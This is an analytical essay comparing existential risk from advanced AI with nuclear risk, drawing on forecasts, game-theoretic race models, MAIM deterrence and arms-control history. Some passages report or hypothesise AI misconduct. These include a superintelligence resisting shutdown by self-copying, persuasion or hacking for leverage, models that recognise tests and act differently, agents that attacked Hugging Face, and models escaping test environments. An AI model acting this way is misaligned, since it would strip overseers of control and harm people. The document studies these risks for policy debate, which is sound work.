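The paper by Chan and colleagues is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. It matters partly because its signatories include Hinton and Bengio, who have warned about AI for years, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Better AI systems would do more of the work of AI research, producing still better systems that could do even more of it. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of its research and development largely on its own, under only broad human supervision, in March 2026, and 26% by August. If AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

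Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Economists compare this growing difficulty with the research capacity that each improvement adds, using a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the added capacity outweighs the difficulty and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress slows even after AI has taken over all the research. One analysis of past AI progress found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. At those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

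Other bottlenecks could prevent this. Researchers have to test ideas by running experiments, and nobody knows whether the computing power those experiments need grows in proportion to the size of the largest models. If it does, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Training a large model can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

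If progress did accelerate this much, it would mainly worsen existing risks by leaving people less time for each decision. Ballistic missiles similarly cut the warning of a nuclear attack from hours to minutes. A company that now has months to study one model before training the next might have days. Staff who no longer do the research themselves could also lose the expertise to spot faults, and a badly trained system might pass its defects on to its successors.

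An intelligence explosion could also remove political safeguards, because existing checks on power work only while no one can vastly outthink everyone else. A country that expected a rival to gain such a lead might attack first, as some states have attacked nuclear programmes to stop them. Chan and colleagues also list reasons for hope. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, experiments and supply chains would slow the spread of new inventions, and AI could help with safety research. They consider the danger "significant enough to warrant urgent attention". This judgement about priorities doesn't imply any particular probability.

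### A lasting risk or a single transition

Bostrom distinguished state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come from moving into a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because a collision becomes more likely the longer humanity goes without a defence. A step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

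The risk of nuclear war mostly accumulates over time. If the chance of war were 0.1% a year, it would be about 10% over one century and 18% over two. Many researchers think of losing control of AI as a transition risk, concentrated in the period when systems far more capable than people first appear. If those first systems had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and later systems added nothing, the total would still be 10% after two centuries. So the argument that a constant nuclear risk makes war inevitable in the long run does not apply to a pure transition risk.

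McAleese argues that the danger would end because a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, would either cause a catastrophe or be safe, and a safe one would be powerful enough to prevent later catastrophes. This argument relies on two large assumptions: that whoever controlled the system would use it for that purpose, and that other people would accept someone holding that much power.

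Some AI risks would last in any case. Misuse remains possible as long as capable models exist and some people want to kill on a large scale. Each new generation of systems could also bring another transition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual picture of one decisive disaster with risk that can accumulate instead of arriving as a single event.

Nuclear weapons also went through an early transition period, when arsenals were vulnerable to a first strike and leaders had little experience of nuclear crises. AI might follow the same pattern, with a dangerous start and then a lower risk that never quite disappears.

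### Could AI prevent more catastrophes than it causes?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a strong case that building superintelligence could be worth the risk. He compares it to risky heart surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die in surgery, but without it the disease will probably kill him. People already face disease, ageing, war and new biological weapons, so giving up AI would not make them safe. A superintelligent system that did what people wanted could cure diseases, help governments avoid wars and counter new weapons.

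In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that a race to build AI would be profoundly dangerous, but they also describe several ways AI might reduce the risk of war. Economic growth could ease the scarcity that leads states to fight. AI could help verify arms control agreements, and might be less prone than leaders to the misjudgements that cause unintended wars. It might also let governments make promises that they could not later break. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that AI will bring tools for far better coordination and government, as well as a risk of AI takeover.

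If even part of this came true, AI could make the world safer, as Waltz thought nuclear weapons did. But nuclear weapons could deter war as soon as two rivals had them, while many of the benefits people expect from AI would come only after the most dangerous part of the transition.

There is also a limit to how much risk AI can remove. Let *R* be the chance of catastrophe over the next century in a world without advanced AI. Let *A* be the chance that AI causes one, and *R*′ the chance that something else does in a world with AI. AI raises the total risk if

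*A* + (1 − *A*) × *R*′ > *R*

Even if AI prevented every other catastrophe, so that *R*′ were zero, it would still raise the total risk if *A* were larger than *R*. In the forecasts, the chance of a nuclear disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is between 5% and 10% over a century. If *R* were 10% and AI halved it, AI would lower the total risk only if *A* were below about 5.3%.

For the worst outcomes, there is less risk from other sources for AI to remove. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, at about one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about 7% for everything else. On his estimates, AI could not offset its own risk even if it prevented every other existential catastrophe. Much of that 7% comes from engineered pandemics,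 which AI could make more likely before it made them less likely. Nuclear war contributes very little, if the estimate by 80,000 Hours is right.

Bostrom's calculation comes out very differently because he counts ordinary deaths. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

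(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

Almost all of this benefit comes from medicine. Suppose AI did nothing except prevent nuclear war, and that without AI there was a 0.1% chance each year of a war that killed a quarter of humanity. The average person would lose about 0.2 of their 40 years to such a war, so preventing it would justify an AI extinction risk of only about 0.5%.

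The same choice affects how long to wait. In a model that Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), the chance of getting through safely if people launch AI after *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *P*ₜ)

where *h* is the yearly background risk and *P*ₜ is the risk of launching in year *t*. Waiting another year helps if safety research increases the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than *h*. If a year's research reduced the launch risk from 10% to 9%, the chance of a safe launch would rise by 1.1%. That is worth waiting for if *h* covers only catastrophes and is about 0.1%. It is not worth waiting for if *h* also includes ordinary deaths, which Bostrom's 40 years imply are about 2.5% a year.

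McAleese reached a similar result for catastrophes alone. He guessed that each year of research would cut AI risk by one percentage point, while a year's exposure to asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers adds only 0.0001%. Delay would clearly be right if those were the only other dangers, but he thought new technologies such as synthetic biology made the answer less clear.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation and says they need a separate analysis. Including them would make extinction far worse, because extinction would also prevent every later life. For many combinations of assumptions, the best strategy in his model is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime writer on AI risk, responds in *Full speed ahead* that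 he finds it abhorrent, in present circumstances, to argue for faster AI development.

The people who decide when to deploy AGI may not share everyone else's interests. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. On this view, spreading safety techniques does not always make the world safer, because it may persuade such people to deploy AGI sooner.

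AI could also worsen the risks it is supposed to reduce. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) traced how AI's effects on society might feed into six sources of existential risk. Tension between states could affect five of them, through an AI arms race or the use of nuclear or biological weapons. The paper describes its conclusions as highly uncertain and does not estimate the size of any effect. AI could therefore raise or lower other risks overall, but it would have to lower them a great deal to offset even a few percent of risk from AI itself.

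### Comparing the estimates

The forecasting tournament of 2022 put the two technologies side by side. Its participants estimated the chance that each would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or cause extinction, by 2100. These were the median answers:

| Outcome by 2100 | Who answered | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies | Superforecasters | 4% | 2.1% |
| A tenth of humanity dies | Experts on each subject | 8% | 12% |
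| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Experts on each subject | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but about five times as likely to kill everyone. That fits the view that a nuclear war would leave survivors but a hostile superintelligence might not. The experts' answers are harder to compare because each risk was estimated by a different group, made up of people who had chosen to study it.

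AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe have changed little across surveys. McAleese reports that the median respondent to a 2016 survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a later survey, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites, the median of 738 experts was also 5% for an outcome such as human extinction. A larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 participants, again found 5%. Some of its participants instead estimated the chance that a failure to control AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so this figure should have been no higher than the 5% for AI in general. Differences of a few percentage points in such surveys therefore mean little.

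Some people close to the technology have given much higher figures in 2026. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade, as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also reports. That is about a thousand times 80,000 Hours' estimate of existential risk from nuclear war, which covers a period ten times as long. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

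Christiano's change of mind carries some weight, because he had been among the less alarmed. But individual statements can't replace a survey, since worried people have more reason to speak in public. Hubinger and his colleagues may know more about unreleased systems than anyone outside the companies, but no one has seen a catastrophe of this kind, so even they have no past cases from which to estimate its frequency.

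Forecasters can at least check their predictions of AI progress. By the end of 2025, AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and its experts had given it an 8.6% chance. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

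This is a good reason to distrust their estimates of when powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of extinction, which depend on whether such systems would be dangerous and whether people would keep control of them. The tournament's organisers found that participants whose short-term forecasts were more accurate were not clearly more or less worried in their long-term forecasts than the rest.

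## The case that AI is harder to restrain than the bomb

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends partly on whether rivals who see the danger will hold back. Nuclear-armed governments have held back from using their weapons in war since 1945. Apart from accidents, a warhead does no harm until someone decides to launch it, and the prospect of retaliation deters leaders from doing so. Some researchers think nothing similar would restrain the builders of advanced AI. They argue that building the system may itself cause the catastrophe, and that whoever builds it expects to win.

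A trained model stored on a disk does nothing, but building AI is hard to separate from using it because developers have to run a system to train and test it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test at the time. Companies also have to run their AI to get a return on it, whereas a government can deter its enemies with warheads that stay in their silos for decades.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

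Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold the strongest version of this view. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that life on Earth will end if the leading AI companies succeed in making AI that is smarter than people at everything. They mean this literally. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025) notes that they are talking about superintelligence built with current techniques, a condition the book's title leaves out.

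Many goals could lead a system to behave well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. They expect a superintelligent system to act on whatever goals training left it with, and to win any conflict with people who got in its way. Developers could not learn from their mistakes, because the first failure with such a system would leave no chance to try again.

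Switching the system off might not work either. Rendall and colleagues point out that almost any goal would give it a reason to resist shutdown. It could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

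Reviewers have mostly criticized the book for lack of evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that it relies on thought experiments and unexamined premises, and that its definition of intelligence already contains its conclusion. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thinks the book doesn't fully explain its premises and is less coherent than its authors' earlier work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call it the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, but found little of the evidence its title led them to expect. They have a stake in the debate, since they work on AI that automates jobs and critics have told them their work will destroy the world.

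Nobody has built a superintelligence, so neither side has direct evidence. This is a bigger problem for a claim of near-certainty than for a warning. Suppose the argument needs four things to be true: training leaves a system with harmful goals, nobody finds and corrects them in time, the system escapes control, and it then kills everyone. If these steps were independent, being 95% sure of the conclusion would require being almost 99% sure of each step on average. If they are closely connected, the requirement is less severe, but each step must still be at least 95% likely.

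The step about finding and correcting harmful goals looks the weakest, because developers already find and fix many faults in each generation of models. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a method may work on a weak system but fail on a much more capable one. Rendall and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that leading systems can often recognise a test and sometimes behave differently because of it. But they also cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

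AI researchers are also divided. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of those in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but the survey's median estimates of the chance of extinction were low. Kraus also treats the matter as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). He recalls that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". ChatGPT had not yet come out, so Yudkowsky's pessimism does not depend much on how today's systems behave.

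Even Yudkowsky doesn't think catastrophe is inevitable, because people could decide not to build the system. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts that he wanted signatories to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If he is right about the danger, it is still unclear whether fear of it would make rivals stop.

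### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear would not be enough, however large the catastrophe. He compares a nuclear standoff with a race to deploy advanced AI. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. The attack costs *I* and has a chance *p* of disarming the rival, which would win a prize worth *V*. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. If the state waits, peace continues and it gains and loses nothing. Attacking pays if

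*p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I* > 0

so the prize has to be worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. If *D* doubles to 2,000, the figure rises to 18,100. A more destructive war takes a bigger prize to justify, which is deterrence in its simplest form.

In the AI race, *I* is the cost of building and deploying the system, *V* is its value, and *p* is the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, both rivals lose *D*. Let *S* be the share of the prize that goes to the loser of the race. The expected payoffs are

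first to deploy: (1 − *S*) × *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D* − *I*

second: *S* × *p* × *V* − (1 − *p*) × *D*

The loss from catastrophe, (1 − *p*) × *D*, is the same in both lines. It therefore cancels when a rival compares being first with being second, and being first is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*) × *p*]

If the winner takes everything, *S* is zero and the prize needs to be worth only 100. Doubling *D* does not change this figure.

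At a prize of 1,000, the side that deploys first expects to lose 810, and the side that comes second expects to lose 900. Each side therefore does better by deploying than by letting its rival take the prize, even though it expects to lose either way. Deployment would need a prize of 9,100 to be worthwhile in its own right, as in the nuclear case. Tan calls the range between 100 and 9,100 the suicide region. A greater catastrophe widens the region because it raises the upper end without changing the lower end.

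### What the result depends on

The model assumes that if a state waits, its rival will keep the peace in the nuclear case but deploy in the AI case. If a state were certain that its enemy was about to launch a devastating nuclear attack, waiting would mean a loss of 1,000. With the same numbers as before, it would then strike first even if the prize were worthless. This is why Andropov's fear of a surprise attack was dangerous.

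The AI half changes just as much if the rival might hold back. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the first side waits. With *S* at zero, the prize needed to justify deploying first becomes

*V* = [*I* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) × *D*] / *p*

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to deploy first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 4,600 |
| 0% | 9,100 |

The size of the catastrophe matters again if there is any chance that the rival will wait. Tan assumes there is none, because he is modelling a race already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the two sides choose before the race starts. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from an AI catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, because fear of catastrophe can prevent a race from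 starting but no longer restrains either side once each is sure that the other will go ahead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing in simpler numbers before criticising it. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. They object that these numbers leave out how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including the winner.

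Suppose that extra risk lowers each side's payoff by 1.5 whenever either one races. Racing is still better against a rival who races (0.5 versus −1.5), but holding back is now better against a rival who holds back (3 versus 2.5). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither runs off after a rabbit. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks Washington and Beijing should try to turn their competition into a stag hunt.

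Whether the United States and China can restrain AI depends on what each believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since neither its public statements nor its behaviour clearly shows this. They add that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which stand to benefit from it. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

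Among companies, *q* is probably much higher. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Tan's model predicts this behavior from a worried company that expects its rivals to carry on.

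The model also assumes that the winner takes everything. A treaty could guarantee the loser a share of the profits, but with these numbers a modest share would do little to discourage racing. If the loser received 40% of the prize, the threshold for racing would rise only from 100 to 500. The loser's share would have to be about 49.7% to raise the threshold to 18,100, the prize a planner who counted both sides' losses would require. The loser would also have to trust an all-powerful winner to pay.

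Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, question whether the first country to build advanced AI could dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think spies would soon give a rival the same technology. If being second is tolerable, a government has less reason to take a large risk to be first.

Tan's third assumption is that a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. Governments could change this by making a developer deposit money that it would lose if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. In the model, a penalty of 100 raises the threshold from 100 to 1,000. Raising it to the planner's 18,100 would take a penalty of twice *D*, the cost of global ruin, and Tan admits that nobody could deposit that much. He thinks smaller penalties would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive.

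Differences in confidence make the race worse. If a company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the larger the potential catastrophe, the more reason it has to deploy first. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 10% and the rival's at 9%. With *D* at 1,000, that one-point difference lowers the threshold to zero, so the company would deploy even if it expected no profit. Two rival companies can each believe that their own system is safer. Tan sees this reasoning in how Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have justified building advanced AI.

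Time spent on safety research shrinks the suicide region. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the region narrows from 100–9,100 to 20–1,020. But a side that expects to lose the race may not take that time.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a substitute for nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could start with spying and hidden interference in model training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

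In terms of Tan's model, MAIM would lower *q*. A government that trusts its ability to stop a rival can wait, and the size of the catastrophe then affects its decision again.

MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while MAIM is meant to stop a project before it can do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and argue that it therefore needs neither guaranteed retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. The comparison also exposes a weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, whereas the two leading AI powers both have them.

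Sabotage requires a government to know what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible for now, because the most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and because security at most AI companies is lax. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even its developers measure its abilities imprecisely.

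*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage the projects. It also asks whether sabotage could succeed repeatedly and whether governments would develop the methods in time. Projects that need very large training runs would be easier targets, but the targets would become smaller and more numerous as researchers learn to build capable systems with less computing power.

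Bad intelligence could also lead a government to attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this objection to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, and a related one about sudden leaps in capability to Jason Ross Arnold. They reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections, agreed limits and regular talks. This reply is reasonable if governments would attempt sabotage anyway, but weaker if an official doctrine made them more willing to attack.

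The next difficulty is deciding when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line for AI, the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human involvement. They also argue that a red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

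Everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid, but AI may take over AI research gradually, as it seems to be doing at Anthropic. A rival would have to decide what share of the research AI must be doing to trigger a strike, and would need some way to verify that AI had reached that share.

David Abecassis of MIRI raised the related problem that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months or years, and that inspections would let governments agree on an earlier limit. An earlier limit gives governments more time, but they would have to risk a conflict over systems that look less dangerous.

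Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government whose project is sabotaged loses much the same thing as one that gives its project up, plus the money it spent by carrying on. If there is a fair chance that the sabotage fails, carrying on may look like the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined government would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They think the threat could also steer the government away from the riskiest methods, and that a refusal to negotiate would justify stronger action against it. They doubt that any state would continue in the face of such action, whatever the consequences.

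Slowing a rival down would be useful, but it would achieve less than nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear threats have worked best when nobody had to carry them out, whereas MAIM might require repeated attacks on a nuclear-armed state, each of which could escalate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with the other over research that looks harmless, but they think either might take that risk if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. If they are right on both points, a threat to attack would be least believable early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

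Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would last some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. In MIRI's version of the threat, an agreement would come first, and an attack would enforce a rule that other governments had accepted. That would make the red line clearer, but governments would have to agree on it.

### Hiroshima and the nuclear taboo

People knew what an atomic bomb did to a city before any two countries could fight a nuclear war. The LessWrong post *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* suggests that this knowledge helped prevent one, and that an AI disaster that humanity survived might do the same for AI. Its author admits doing little research on the question. The suggestion about Hiroshima is still plausible, because leaders who had seen the photographs could not easily think of the bomb as just a larger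 explosive.

But the demonstration discouraged governments from using the bomb much more than from building it. Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The destroyed city also proved to governments without the bomb that it worked. If the danger from AI lies in building it, a disaster that showed its power could frighten some governments and convince others that they need the technology.

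Tan is even more sceptical about warning shots. In his model, a disaster that raises people's estimate of *D* changes nothing, because *D* cancels out, unless each side thinks it is the more careful one, in which case the disaster speeds up the race. He allows that a disaster could help if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize. It might also help by convincing each side that the other is now frightened enough to wait, a possibility his model leaves out.

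After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused training again in September after further incidents. These pauses show that a warning can slow a company even when nobody dies. But the first was short, the second is recent, and OpenAI made both alone, so they don't show that a warning can stop a race.

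Many scholars think that states have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because of a moral rule, which Nina Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo, and not only because they fear retaliation. Her best evidence comes from wars, such as Vietnam, in which the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation from its opponent. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would have to be destroyed, but Eisenhower never ordered a nuclear attack.

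The taboo may be weaker among the public than the long record of non-use suggests. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. About 60% said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

No comparable taboo exists against building superintelligence, which several companies openly pursue. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but expect attitudes to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A taboo is easier to keep when everyone can tell whether someone has broken it, and nobody agrees on when a capable AI system becomes a superintelligence, whereas it is clear whether a weapon is nuclear. People also hope to gain much more from advanced AI than they gained from nuclear technology, which makes a taboo harder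 to establish.

### Agreements then and now

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis and 18 years after Hiroshima. They also agreed that year to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and agreed to the first limits on their own missiles in 1972. They could accept those limits partly because each could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines in port.

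The corresponding efforts for AI are much newer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators can report on a company's safety without slowing it down, so the companies accepted the step that hinders them least in a race.

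Kluth describes the remaining difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be safer if both slowed down but has to assume that the other may cheat. He notes that players can learn to cooperate if they meet repeatedly, as the superpowers did. AI companies also meet repeatedly, because they release new models every few months. But this cooperation depends on the threat of punishment in the next round, which may not deter a company that expects the next model to decide the contest.

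President Trump has shown little interest in a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September he nevertheless signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. No Chinese company is included, so the accord gives the American companies no assurance about their foreign rivals.

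The closest counterpart to the hotline is a channel for AI incidents, which the United States announced on 25 September after Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reports a new series of talks, with the next round due by November. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a call could stop the victim from treating the attack as a deliberate act of war. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

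None of these steps limits what anyone may build, and a treaty that set such limits would need a way to check compliance. Tan thinks inspections would reduce the pressure early in a race, because a government that could see its rival was far behind would have time to work on safety. Near the end, they might increase the pressure, because a government that saw it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. He therefore wants inspections to come with an agreement to share the benefits of winning.

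Other researchers would give the most advanced AI work to a single international body. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Rendall and colleagues expect such proposals to meet some of the same obstacles today.

They are more hopeful about sharing safety research. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a similar reason to share methods of controlling AI. The parallel is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

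## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

The parallel with nuclear locks is one of many that fit AI only in part. Some critics think the differences are serious enough that people would judge AI better without comparing it to the bomb. Some of them think the comparison makes AI look more dangerous than anyone has shown it to be, while others think it makes AI look easier to manage than it is.

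### What Hiroshima proved

The bombings of August 1945 left no doubt that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. AI, by contrast, has not yet caused mass deaths, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*. A 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, summarised in Romanian in Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, notes that models have broken out of their test environments, but that this has done no large-scale damage and is remote from most people's lives. It therefore argues that such incidents alone are unlikely to produce lasting pressure for oversight.

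Physicists could also predict the bomb before it existed. In 1939 they measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and the number was high enough to sustain a chain reaction. AI researchers have no theory that predicts how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. The closest thing they have is *r*, the returns to research effort, which concerns only how fast AI would improve.

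But scientists first tried to restrain the bomb in the years before Hiroshima, so anyone who waited for Hiroshima as proof would have missed those early efforts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several studies that compare AI today with the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test. One of them, by Katja Grace, examines the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research secret and warned governments before anyone had built a bomb. She found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best.

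Hiroshima is also weaker evidence than the objection suggests, because it could not show that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. That claim rests mostly on disputed forecasts of famine, so it is an inference, as is the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. The nuclear claim has much better support, because the warheads exist and researchers can study fires, soot and crops separately.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

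In the summer of 1942, physicists in the American atomic bomb programme that became the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen. If a bomb heated it enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the world.

Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others checked this by comparing two rates. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse, and it loses energy when its electrons give off radiation that escapes. Let *G* be the rate of gain and *L* the rate of loss at a given temperature. The reaction can sustain itself only if, at some temperature,

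*G* > *L*

The physicists concluded that the losses would always be larger. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused very easily, and still found that losses exceeded gains by a factor of at least about 1.6. The margin was that narrow only at temperatures far above those of any bomb then planned.

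Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* cites the episode as a model of discipline because the physicists took an extreme possibility seriously and tested it. It calls for the same treatment of Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months AI agents could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. It also objects to including extinction in a risk calculation before anyone has established how likely it is, since almost any sacrifice to avoid it then seems acceptable.

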